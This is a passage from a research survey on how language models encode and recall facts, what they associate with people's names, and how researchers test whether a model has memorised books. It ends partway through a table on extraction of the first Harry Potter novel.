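The results also show that Gemini 3 Pro did worse on obscure facts mostly because it failed to recall them, whereas the usual explanation is that models have not stored them. It encoded 99.5 per cent of the facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5 per cent of those from the least visited fifth. Among the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6 per cent from the popular pages and 63.3 per cent from the unpopular ones.

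Calderon and colleagues also conclude that making a model larger increases what it stores but does not necessarily improve its recall. As Gemma 3 grew from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, recall failures rose from 13 to about 32 per cent of all facts. But the larger model had encoded far more facts that it could fail to recall. Among the facts each model had encoded, direct recall improved from about 6 per cent in the smallest model to about 47 per cent in the largest.

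The two definitions would produce a gap between encoding and knowing even if every question were equally hard. Suppose a model passes each task with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. It would encode 99 per cent of facts, because it would miss one only if it failed both encoding tasks, but it would know only 66 per cent, because knowing a fact requires passing all four questions (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Success on one question about a fact makes success on another more likely, so the real effect must be smaller. GPT-5 failed at least one of the two unreversed questions for 17.1 per cent of the facts it had encoded, and much of the remaining gap comes from the reversed questions.

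Wording appears to matter less than it did for BERT. In 104 statistical tests, Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in overall success rates between questions worded closely to the article and questions in everyday language. But the rates would also match if a model failed some facts in one wording and an equal number of different facts in the other. Comparing answers fact by fact, as ParaRel does, would reveal such failures.

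### Does the context give the answer away?

The finding that leading models encode nearly everything holds only if the context brings out what a model has stored without indirectly supplying the answer. The passage about Love and Money names the band's home city, its other three founders and the band they came from. A model that merely associates Bobby Paterson with those musicians could complete the sentence without having stored that he helped form the band.

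Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by choosing answers that should be hard to guess from the text and by switching thinking off. The smallest Gemma model encoded 14 per cent of the facts, so the passages evidently do not make most answers obvious. But a larger model can infer more from the same clues, so some of the rise from 14 to 98 per cent may reflect better inference.

The researchers also point out that thinking recovered less than 20 per cent of the facts that a model had not encoded, a much smaller share than for encoded facts. They take this as a sign that thinking mainly helps models to reach stored facts. But facts that are easy to infer from the context are probably also easier to work out with thinking, so the same pattern could arise if some of the "encoded" facts were inferences. A more direct check would use articles about events after a model's training. Correct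 completions would then have to be inferences, and would show how often the context is enough to supply the answer.

A model may also complete a passage correctly because it has memorised the text verbatim. If it can continue the article but cannot answer questions about it, it may have stored the passage and learned little about the fact. Calderon and colleagues count reproducing a fact in its original context as sufficient evidence of encoding, so what they count as recall failures may include facts that the model has stored only as part of a memorised text.

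All the facts come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, which developers are likely to include in training data. The researchers also discarded facts when a Google search returned several answers or a request for clarification. The 95 to 98 per cent therefore applies to well-documented facts, and even the "rare" ones have a Wikipedia page. The researchers acknowledge that the results may not carry over to other kinds of text.

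Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro selected the facts, wrote and filtered the questions, and graded the answers, including those of other Gemini models. To check the grading, the researchers had GPT-5 regrade 4,160 of the answers, and the two graders agreed on 98.2 per cent. They also reviewed by hand 237 facts for which four leading models had all failed the same question, and removed 43 with faulty material. In a sample of 50 facts that three of the four models had got wrong, they found three errors.

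These checks support the grading, but they can't show whether the facts Gemini selected favour Gemini models. Still, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 also encoded more than 95 per cent of the facts, so high encoding is not unique to Google's models. The main results held when the researchers treated vague answers differently, and when they required a score above 0.99 instead of 0.5.

### Facts that work in one direction

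WikiProfile includes reversed questions because a model that has learned a fact in one direction often cannot give it in the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The Reversal Curse*, using invented people to be sure the model had never seen the facts before.

*The Reversal Curse* describes an experiment in which GPT-3 was trained further on short statements such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". Each set contained 30 facts, with 30 paraphrases of each. After training on facts with the description first, GPT-3 gave the right name for 96.7 per cent of descriptions, but the right description for only 0.1 per cent of names. After training on facts with the name first, it gave the right description for 50 per cent of names, but never the right name for a description. In that last test, it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random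 name from the same set.

Adding paraphrases, using a larger dataset and including other facts in both orders did not help. The models could easily reverse a statement in the prompt, but they failed to reverse one learned in training.

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When given the parent from each of those 1,573 pairs, it could name the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. This evidence is weaker, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often the training text named the parent first and how often the celebrity. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about private people. However, base versions of Llama, which had no such training, also did much better at naming parents than children.

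A likely cause is that next-token models only learn to predict what comes later in a text. A sentence that begins with *Abyssal Melodies* and ends with Uriah Hawthorne trains the model to produce the name after the title, but not the title after the name. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this explanation. On one reversal task, Llama scored 0 per cent, while GLM, whose training involves filling in blanks, scored about 80 per cent. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on ordinary text and on the same text with its word order reversed, keeping names intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks.

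In WikiProfile the gap is much smaller. GPT-5 directly recalled 74 per cent of its encoded facts on the reversed questions, about 9 points lower than on the ordinary ones. Real facts usually appear in many texts, some of which probably state them the other way round, whereas Berglund and colleagues controlled the order completely.

Calderon and colleagues also test the models with multiple-choice questions. The reversed question about Bobby Paterson has four options: Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. In this format, reversed questions were easier than ordinary ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. Models could therefore recognise answers that they failed to produce. The researchers conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

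Multiple-choice questions show that a model has stored something about the fact, but they may not show that the association works in both directions. Once "Love and Money" is among the options, the model can use what it learned in the original direction, from the band to its bassist, to check which option fits, without having to recall the band's name from Bobby Paterson's. This would also explain how GPT-3 could learn a fact well in one direction yet give the reversed answer no extra probability.

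*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes a probe that reveals less of the answer than multiple choice does. It supplies the first token of the right answer, and the model has to produce the rest. For comparison, it also supplies first tokens of wrong answers that are of the same type and equally probable beforehand. If the model answered correctly only when given the right token, that would be evidence that it had stored the fact but needed a cue to produce it.

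### Answers that a classifier can find

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for stored facts without relying on what the model writes. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) did this with three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using about 1,700 questions about who a person is married to, which company makes a product, which record label a musician is signed to and who wrote a book.

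For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the right answer if it had not come up. They then defined knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones:

knowledge = (pairs with the right answer ranked higher) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

This score depends on how one ranks the answers. The researchers tried three external measures, which use only the model's output probabilities: the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Their internal measure was a simple classifier trained on about 2,000 other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones. It used the model's internal activity after the model processes a question and an answer.

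One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. The list contained two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Ranking by probability put three of the pairs in the right order, while asking the model whether each answer was true got five right and the classifier got all eight right.

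Across the three models, the classifier scored on average 40 per cent higher than the best external measure. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. For 9 per cent of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. Chance would explain some of these cases if the lists of wrong answers were short. With 50 different wrong answers, a random ranking would put the right answer first about 2 per cent of the time.

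Gekhman and colleagues call this hidden knowledge. They give good evidence that a model's internal activity contains information about correctness that its probabilities do not reflect. It is less clear that all of the gap consists of stored facts, because the classifier, unlike the external measures, was trained on labelled examples and may have learned which kinds of answer tend to be right. The researchers reduced this risk by keeping the test facts out of the training set and by comparing answers to the same question, where a general sense of the question's difficulty would not help.

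Finding the right answer in a list is also easier than producing it. Accuracy rose from 21.2 per cent to 23.7 per cent when the classifier chose from the 1,000 sampled answers, and it would have been 32 per cent if the right answer had always been on the list.

Calderon and colleagues suggest that some of this hidden knowledge may be facts a model could give in the right context. If so, the classifier and the Wikipedia passage are two ways of detecting the same failure of recall. The two studies used different models and facts, so comparing them cannot settle whether this is right.

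### Why thinking helps with simple facts

Thinking helps a model with mathematics because the model can work through a problem in steps. It is less obvious why thinking should help a model recall where Oasis played their first gig, since that question has no steps to work through.

One explanation is that thinking makes a model's answers more varied, so that it hits on the right one more often by chance. If so, thinking would increase the number of questions a model gets right at least once in eight attempts, but not the number it gets right nearly every time. Calderon and colleagues found that models trained to think improved on both measures. When the larger Gemma 3 models, which have no such training, were prompted to think step by step, they got more questions right at least once but fewer right consistently. More varied answers may explain most of the effect in those models.

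Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested why thinking helps. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This raised accuracy from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent on one set of factual questions, and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on another. Using the phrase once helped less, so switching the model into its thinking mode does not fully explain the improvement. Each extra token gives the model another round of calculation before it answers, and the model seems able to use this even when the words carry no information. On the harder set of questions, the benefit grew up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

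Filler never helped as much as real thinking, in which the model often mentions related facts. The researchers extracted these facts, removed any that gave the answer, and put the rest before the question with thinking switched off. This short list recovered most of the gain from thinking, measured by how often at least one of up to 100 answers was right. Recalling that Oasis came from Manchester might similarly help a model recall the Boardwalk.

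The related facts can also be wrong. When a model invented facts in its thinking, its final answer was more likely to be wrong. Favouring attempts whose stated facts passed a check raised accuracy.

Developers can train models to recall facts better. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four models on trivia questions with and without an instruction to think step by step, and concluded that, unless prompted, models do not think in the way that best helps recall. Training that rewarded correct answers improved their recall. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) used similar training to make models directly give right answers that they had previously produced only on rare attempts. The method requires the right answer to turn up occasionally, so it would probably do little for the facts in *Inside-Out* that never appeared in 1,000 attempts.

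The newest models in WikiProfile are GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, and recall may have improved since. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested more recent models on obscure questions for which sources document several different answers. The strongest models nearly always gave at least one answer but often left out others. Open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gave every documented answer to 5.5 per cent of the questions on average, while the best open model with more than a trillion parameters did so for 52.4 per cent. Thinking substantially helped some leading models to give complete answers, but not consistently. The test does not show whether a model had stored the answers it left out, so the omissions could be failures of encoding or of recall.

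## What does a model associate with people's names?

A model can make predictions about a person from the name alone. BERT, for example, links men's and women's names with different jobs because it learned from text about other people with such names. If the person is well known, the model may also have stored facts about that person. Researchers study associations with groups mainly because of concerns about fairness, and associations with individuals mainly because of privacy.

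### Swapping "man" for "woman" in the training text

*Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (Webster, Wang and colleagues, 2020) measures how much BERT's predictions depend on gender. Its test, DisCo, uses templates such as "[PERSON] studied _ at college". The test fills the first slot with either a first name or a noun such as "the poetess", and records BERT's three most likely words for the blank. It then counts the words that BERT predicts significantly more often for one gender than for the other, and averages this count over the templates. When the researchers grouped the names and nouns at random instead of by gender, the score was 0.0 or 0.1, so chance has little effect on it.

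The larger BERT scored 1.0 with nouns and 3.4 with names. To weaken these associations, Webster and colleagues trained a new copy on Wikipedia text in which every sentence with a gendered word also had a swapped version, so "the man who pioneered the church" appeared alongside "the woman who pioneered the church". They did not swap names. The new copy, one of the models released as Zari, scored 0.1 with nouns but still 3.1 with names. Google PAIR reports the same pattern for jobs. Zari no longer favours "he" for doctors and "she" for nurses, but it associates masculine names with doctors only slightly less than BERT does.

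A model can therefore lose an association with "man" and keep it with "James", but the two are not wholly separate. In another experiment, the researchers swapped names beginning with A to M for names of a randomly chosen gender. The score for these names fell from 3.9 to 1.2. For names beginning with N to Z, which they had left unchanged, it fell from 2.5 to 2.0. This smaller drop suggests that the training also weakened a more general association with gender.

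Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, reduced associations with names more than word swapping did, and it doesn't need a list of words to swap. Raising the dropout rate cut BERT's name score from 3.4 to 0.7. It also made BERT worse at working out which words in a text refer to the same person, lowering its accuracy score from 0.93 to 0.88.

### Assistants that pass the direct tests

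Developers have since used post-training to discourage open stereotyping. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 questions about people that it had too little information to answer, where a biased model might rely on a stereotype. GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98 per cent of the time.

The researchers then adapted a psychological test in which people sort words into categories by pressing keys. People tend to respond faster when a pairing fits a stereotype. Bai and colleagues instead gave each model a list of words and asked it to write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, after each. With words about weddings and offices, the score is

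bias = (share of Julia's words that are about weddings) + (share of Ben's words that are about offices) − 1

A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means that the model assigned every word to the stereotypical name. In one run, GPT-4 assigned seven school subjects to "girl", five of them in the arts and humanities, and seven to "boy", five of them in science and mathematics. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. Choosing between "white" and "black", GPT-4 put "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1. Across eight models and 33,600 prompts, the researchers found bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes, and larger models tended to score higher.

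The score measures how consistently a model chooses the stereotypical name, not how strongly it associates that name with the word. If "wedding" fits Julia only slightly better than Ben, a model that always picks the better fit will pick Julia every time. An assistant may also treat the task as a request to sort the words as most people would. Bai and colleagues do not necessarily want a score of zero, because a model that cannot detect stereotypes might produce one.

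Newer work also finds a contrast between direct and indirect tests. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports that seven models showed no bias when asked directly, but mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender", in both English and Spanish. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared scores on the same kind of indirect test with thinking on and off, and found that thinking reduced the bias in some cases but not in others.

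The way a person writes can indicate their group even when the text contains no name. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) found that models judge speakers of African American English less favourably when only the dialect varies. The preprint's title lists what these judgements concern: *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024).

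### Do the associations affect decisions?

Bai and colleagues also asked models to make small decisions. For example, a model wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which a workshop on management. GPT-4 tended to give Ben the management workshop. Across all topics, the odds of a decision against the disadvantaged group were about 2.7 times as high at a word-association score of 1 as at a score of 0. If the probability of such a decision were 50 per cent at a score of 0, it would be about 73 per cent at a score of 1.

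This is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt. Having just put "Julia" after "wedding", it may have made its decision match. The bias also shrank when the researchers asked about one person at a time. GPT-4 then agreed in 91 per cent of cases that female students should study science, and in every case that they should study humanities.

Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, kept the two tasks separate. Eight models had to divide 100 points among universities of differing prestige, and among types of secondary school, for people with various Chilean surnames, some typical of Santiago's elite. Seven models gave high-status institutions significantly more points for elite surnames than for common ones. The difference ranged from 7 points for Llama 4 Maverick to 62 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. When the instructions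 allowed it, four models always declined to infer anything from a surname, although three of those four had shown a significant difference when they had to answer.

The models then scored candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each profile appeared twice, identical except for the surname, which was elite in one version and common in the other. In five models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, the surname made a difference of less than a tenth of a standard deviation, the limit that Abdullah X had set in advance for a negligible effect. The results for the other three were borderline or too imprecise to tell, but none showed a clear and sizeable advantage for elite names.

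Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.20, which could easily be chance (p = 0.63). A correlation would have been hard to detect with so few models and decision effects so close to zero. The near-zero effects are better evidence that a model can have a strong association that doesn't affect its decisions.

The two studies are compatible because they tested different kinds of decision. Abdullah X's profiles contained four kinds of relevant evidence, and the main version also gave the weight of each. Nothing in the prompt settled whether Julia or Ben should lead the workshop on weddings, so even a slight association could decide it.

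In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 play characters of different races, genders and political views, with 20 characters per group. Each character chose between two reasonable actions, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. The groups' choices differed significantly in 506 scenarios. In 20 scenarios about how to get in touch with someone, for example, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose formal channels 40 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for White, Black and Asian characters.

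Alexander and colleagues searched for such cases and could replace a scenario up to three times if it showed no difference, so their total does not estimate how common the problem is. Chance alone would produce a significant result in at most about 19 per cent, or about 150, of the 804 combinations of activity and group they tried, so most of the 506 are probably real differences. GPT-5.4 was playing these people rather than judging them, so the results apply most directly to simulations of people and to AI agents that guess what a user would want.

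### Names in one piece and names in several

Tests that compare names assume the names differ only in what they suggest about a person. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, point out that names may also differ in how a model splits them into tokens. A model may have a single token for "Emily" but split "Emilee" into "Emi" and "lee".

Of nearly 500,000 first names from Florida's voter register, only 4,052 were a single token in the vocabularies of all 12 models checked. Among the more common names, 47 per cent of those typical of white people were a single token in at least one vocabulary, compared with 18 per cent of those typical of Black people. The figures were 50 per cent for men's names and 26 per cent for women's. Differences in frequency and length did not fully explain these gaps.

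To test whether splitting a name into several tokens matters, Nayeem and Rafiei made 200 pairs of names with the same gender and ethnic association and similar frequency and length. One name in each pair was a single token and the other was two or three. They put the names into prompts about fellowships, jobs, loans and medical assessments, and calculated which adjectives three models favoured at intermediate layers. On average, the models assigned 2 to 3 percentage points more probability to adjectives at one end of each scale, such as "excellent" for a fellowship and "worried" for a patient, when the name was a single token.

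This need not mean better treatment for people with single-token names. By the final layer, the difference had shrunk for fellowships and reversed for jobs and medical assessments. The researchers do not claim that splitting a name causes the difference, since they could not measure how often each name occurred in the training text. Still, a study that finds a gap between white and Black names may partly be measuring the effect of how many tokens each name is split into. Abdullah X's rare surnames offer some protection against this, because models probably split many of them too. Elite surnames received more high-status points than the rare ones in all eight models.

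### From WikiMem to LMP2

In *What Should LLMs Forget?*, Staufer (2025) introduces WikiMem, a test of what a model associates with an individual's full name. It is meant to help people exercise their right under European law to have personal data erased. The test covers 243 attributes from Wikidata, such as occupation, spouse and blood type. Each attribute has 11 basic wordings, and the test compares the true value with 100 false alternatives. For example, it compares "Simone de Beauvoir was born in Paris" with the same sentence naming other places.

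Paris might score well simply because it is a common birthplace, or because the name sounds French. WikiMem therefore adjusts the log-likelihood, L, of each sentence:

score = [L(name, value) − L(generic, value)] − average of [L(similar name, value) − L(generic, value)]

The generic subject is "this person". The similar names are scrambled versions of the real one, such as "Enaj Doe" for "Jane Doe". If Beauvoir's name raised the log-likelihood of the Paris sentence by 5 compared with "this person", and the scrambled names raised it by 2 (invented numbers), the score would be the difference, 3. WikiMem counts the fact as stored if a true value has the highest score.

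The generic subject appears in both brackets of this formula, so it cancels out, leaving a comparison between the real name and its scrambled versions. The scrambled versions may keep some of the sound of a name, but "Enaj" is a poor clue to whether someone is a woman, so the adjustment cannot remove everything a model could guess from "Jane".

Staufer tested 15 models on 100 well-known people and 100 lesser-known ones. On a strict measure that rewards consistency across wordings, Llama 3.1 8B's rate of stored facts was 38.8 per cent for well-known people and 22.4 per cent for lesser-known ones. When one successful wording was enough, the rate for well-known people exceeded 80 per cent.

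WikiMem needs the probability of whole sentences, which most commercial models do not provide. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) adapts it into LMP2 (Language Model Privacy Probe), a browser tool that lets people look up their own names. The user enters a full name, picks from 50 attributes and types in the true values. The tool then gives the model sentences that break off two letters into the last word, such as "Harry Potter's residence is Ho", and instructs it to return only the corrected last word, which here might be "Hogwarts".

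LMP2 uses up to five wordings for each attribute. It tries each wording with the first two letters of the true value and with 20 random pairs of letters, which replace the false alternatives. An attribute with one true value therefore takes about 105 requests. The tool ranks the model's answers by how often they appear and how probable they are, after adjusting for what the model returns for "this person". When a company hides the probabilities, each answer counts as one vote, or as none if the model gives the same answer for "this person". The user sees the top answers and a confidence score, which is high when the answers converge on one value.

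### Famous people, invented people and everyone else

Staufer and Morehouse first ran the method on eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Grok-3, with the names of 100 famous people and 100 invented ones. No model can have stored facts about invented people, so its answers about them must come from the name or from general tendencies. Most models had clearly higher confidence in their answers about the famous people. When GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave a famous person's date of birth, they were right at least 83 per cent of the time. An exact date is almost impossible to guess, so this is good evidence that the models had stored the dates.

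However, confident answers were not always correct. Many models repeatedly gave "ambidextrous" for a person's handedness and "+1" for their phone number.

Then 303 EU residents used LMP2 to see what GPT-4o linked to their own names. Its top answer was right 45 per cent of the time. The first 11 rows of the table show the attributes for which it was right at least 60 per cent of the time, and the last three show some on which it did badly. The final column gives the share of participants who said the information was online.

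| Attribute | Participants who chose it | Top answer correct (%) | Online (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94.4 | 86.9 |
| Number of people killed | 8 | 87.5 | 0 |
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 83.6 | 44.3 |
| Native language | 56 | 76.8 | 66.1 |
| Eye colour | 54 | 72.2 | 33.3 |
| Hair colour | 43 | 72.1 | 65.1 |
| Facial hair | 14 | 71.4 | 50.0 |
| Awards received | 3 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
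| Languages spoken | 30 | 63.3 | 73.3 |
| Country of citizenship | 28 | 62.1 | 62.1 |
| Place of education | 10 | 60.0 | 50.0 |
| Occupation | 30 | 6.7 | 83.3 |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4.4 | 48.9 |
| Height | 47 | 0 | 19.1 |

The figure of 11 attributes needs some caution because only three people tested awards, and only eight tested the number of people they had killed, for which a model could safely guess zero.

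### Is a correct eye colour stored or inferred?

If GPT-4o gives the right eye colour for someone who is not famous, it may have stored a description of that person or just named a common colour. It may also have guessed from the name, as models do in tests of facts. Staufer and Morehouse argue that GPT-4o was not just naming common colours, because its accuracy stayed fairly high for less common ones. They call this analysis exploratory and accept that GPT-4o may have used clues in the names, for instance by favouring blue for a Polish name and brown for a Portuguese one.

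The design of LMP2 suggests another explanation. For someone with blue eyes, some of the prompts end in "bl", and hardly any eye colour other than blue begins that way. The random pairs always contain a vowel, so they never include "bl", or the "br" of brown. Comparing the name with "this person" should remove part of this advantage, because the model can complete that sentence with "blue" too. But in a check on famous people, the share of facts counted as stored was 53 to 54 per cent whether the tool used 50 random pairs or none, so the prompts with the true letters seem to matter most. Participants could test this by entering a false eye colour and seeing whether the tool returns it.

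Other results also suggest that most of these attributes were inferred from names rather than memorised. Accuracy was 50.3 per cent among participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28.4 per cent among those who thought it did not. People with rare names should be easier to identify in training text, but GPT-4o was right slightly less often about them (45.6 per cent) than about people with common names (50 per cent). It also did very badly on occupations, although most participants said theirs was online. Occupations are hard to guess from names, but a model that had memorised much about these people should have done better.

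Staufer and Morehouse think that inference does not fully explain GPT-4o's accuracy, because the model was right about 60.8 per cent of attributes that participants had seen or put online and 32.2 per cent of the rest. But this comparison mixes different attributes. Gender is often online and also easy to guess, while height is usually neither. It would be more informative to compare the model's accuracy on a single attribute, such as eye colour, between people who have it online and people who do not.

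In a follow-up paper, *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) conclude that the output alone does not show whether a model stored a record, combined several clues or relied on what is common. They argue that the effect on the person is similar in every case, because the model attaches the claim to their name. They therefore recommend that regulators treat consistent answers about an identifiable person as personal data, even when the answers are wrong.

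Participants regarded only 4 per cent of the answers as privacy violations, but 72 per cent wanted to be able to have such data erased or corrected. They mostly looked up harmless attributes. Phone numbers, home addresses and medical conditions had caused the most concern in an earlier survey of 155 people. Only four participants tested their phone number and only nine tested a medical condition, and GPT-4o got none of these right.

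## How can one tell that a model has stored a book?

It is easier to test whether a model has stored a novel than whether it has stored information about a private individual, because researchers have the novel's exact text and can compare the model's output with it. Some researchers hide a word in a passage and check whether the model can supply it, as in the probes described so far. Others give the model the start of a passage and check whether it continues in the book's own words.

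### Guessing a character's name

Many blanks in a novel are easy to fill without having read it. *Speak, Memory* (Chang, Soni and colleagues, 2023) made the task harder by hiding a character's name. Its test, the name cloze, uses passages of 40 to 60 tokens that contain no other names. In one passage, someone and his family set off for the farm with baskets of seed-yams after heavy rain. GPT-4 correctly answered Okonkwo, from Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart*.

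The researchers took 100 such passages from each of 571 works of fiction. Always answering "Mary", the most common name, would be right 0.6 per cent of the time. One of the researchers tried the task using only the passages and got none right. The table shows the percentage of names that two OpenAI models got right for some of the books.

| Book | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* | 98 | 82 |
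| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 76 | 43 |
| *The Scarlet Letter* | 74 | 29 |
| *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes* | 72 | 11 |
| *1984* | 57 | 30 |
| *The Fellowship of the Ring* | 51 | 20 |
| *Fifty Shades of Grey* | 49 | 16 |

GPT-4 averaged 24.4 per cent on novels published before 1923 and 23.5 per cent on science fiction and fantasy. It scored between 1.7 and 5.4 per cent in every other category and did worst on novels by Black authors and on English-language fiction from outside the United States and Britain.

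The scores were higher for books with more text on the web. Chang and colleagues searched for ten-word strings from each book and counted the results. The correlation between the number of Google results and GPT-4's score was 0.74 for books published before 1928 and 0.37 for later books. Strings from the first Harry Potter novel produced 3,074 results on average, compared with 41 for *A Game of Thrones*. The researchers suspect that popularity raises both the number of results and the score, since people copy and quote popular books more often, online and elsewhere.

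Chang and colleagues also ran the test on BERT, which scored close to zero on everything except *Fifty Shades of Grey*, where it got 13 per cent. BERT was trained partly on a collection whose creators described it as free books by unpublished authors. When Chang and colleagues searched the collection, they found *Fifty Shades of Grey*, which had started out as self-published fan fiction. In this case the test correctly identified a book in the training data.

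A high score is weaker evidence that a model has stored the book's wording. If a passage mentions a white rabbit, a model that recognises the story can answer "Alice" without having stored any of its sentences. GPT-4 also seems to favour some names. Its wrong answers were about four times as likely to come from one of its best-known books as from one of its least-known. Zhang, Seminck and Amsili (2024) conclude that the name cloze cannot settle whether a developer violated copyright in training a model, partly because the model may recognise a book without having memorised it verbatim.

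### The same novels in new translations

One way to separate a book's content from its wording is to translate it. In *OWL*, Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025) matched passages from 20 English-language books with published translations in Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese. They also machine-translated the passages into six languages in which they could find no edition of these books: Sesotho, Yoruba, Setswana, Tahitian, Maithili and Malagasy. They balanced the names across passages, because the answer to many passages in the original test was a main character such as Alice.

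The models had to supply a hidden name and, in a separate task, identify the book's title and author. The table shows the percentage that GPT-4o got right.

| Task | English original | Published translations | New translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden name | 38.6 | 19.7 | 6.3 |
| Title and author | 92.3 | 83.4 | 69.4 |

On books published in 2024, which the models had probably not seen, scores were close to zero.

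GPT-4o could not have stored the wording of the new translations, so its correct answers there must come from what it had learned about the books in other languages. The fall from 38.6 to 6.3 per cent suggests that the English score depends heavily on stored wording. But some of the fall probably comes from clumsy translations and GPT-4o's weaker command of languages such as Tahitian, so these figures don't show how much of the English score comes from stored wording.

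The 69.4 per cent for titles and authors is weaker evidence than it looks that a model can carry a whole story from one language to another, because models seem to identify these passages mostly by the characters' names. Across all the models, hiding the name cut the average score from 36.5 to 6.7 per cent on new translations, and from 63.8 to 33.6 per cent on English passages. A model that connects "Okonkwo" with *Things Fall Apart* has stored a fact about the book, which it could have learned from a review.

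Srivastava and colleagues also shuffled the words within each passage. This lowered the average score for hidden names in English by as much as 11.7 percentage points, so the models were partly relying on word order, as one would expect if they had stored sentences. Scores for identifying titles in translation fell less, by 3 to 8 points.

### Fifty tokens in, fifty tokens out

Extraction is a more direct test for stored wording. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that suitable prompts could get a language model to reproduce parts of its training text. In the now-standard test, researchers take 100 consecutive tokens from a training text, give the model the first 50, and check whether it writes the other 50 exactly. The test works best with base models, because a chatbot may reply to the passage instead of continuing it.

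In the simplest test, the model continues a passage by picking its most likely token at every step. The test checks only whether this one continuation matches the book, so it can miss a stored passage. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 1 gave Fitzgerald's exact words a probability of 14.31 per cent, but always picking the most likely token led to a slightly different text with a probability of 14.77 per cent. The simple test counts this as a failure, although the model would write the exact passage about once in every seven attempts.

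Jamie Hayes and colleagues therefore proposed measuring the probability of the target text. As for any sentence, this is the product of the token probabilities:

p(target) = p(token 1 | prefix) × p(token 2 | prefix, token 1) × … × p(token 50 | prefix, tokens 1 to 49)

If a model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99, the whole passage has a probability of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent. At 0.9 per token, the probability falls to about 0.5 per cent, and at 0.5 it is about one in a thousand trillion. The passage therefore has a noticeable probability only if the model is close to certain of nearly every token, which is very unusual for a passage it has not memorised. Researchers can read all 50 probabilities from a single run, without generating thousands of continuations and counting the matches.

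### Two hundred books, fourteen models

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, used this method on 200 books and 14 open models. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta used in training Llama. The researchers picked half of the 200 at random, and the other half included popular and obscure titles and works connected with authors who were suing Meta.

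To cover a whole book, the program starts a new 100-token passage every ten characters, which gives about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. It counts a target as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1 per cent, which requires an average of about 87 per cent per token. A book's coverage is the share of its characters in at least one extracted target.

Most of the models had memorised very little of most of the books. The main exception was Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. On average, it had memorised about 0.6 per cent of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but it had stored a few books almost whole. It had memorised effectively all of *1984*, and its coverage of the first Harry Potter novel was about 96.3 per cent. For *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta, coverage was below 0.4 per cent in every model at the thresholds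 in the table below.

The table shows the percentage of the first Harry Potter novel that lies in targets whose probability reaches each of three higher thresholds. Pythia is a family of open models built for research and also trained on Books3.

| Model | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
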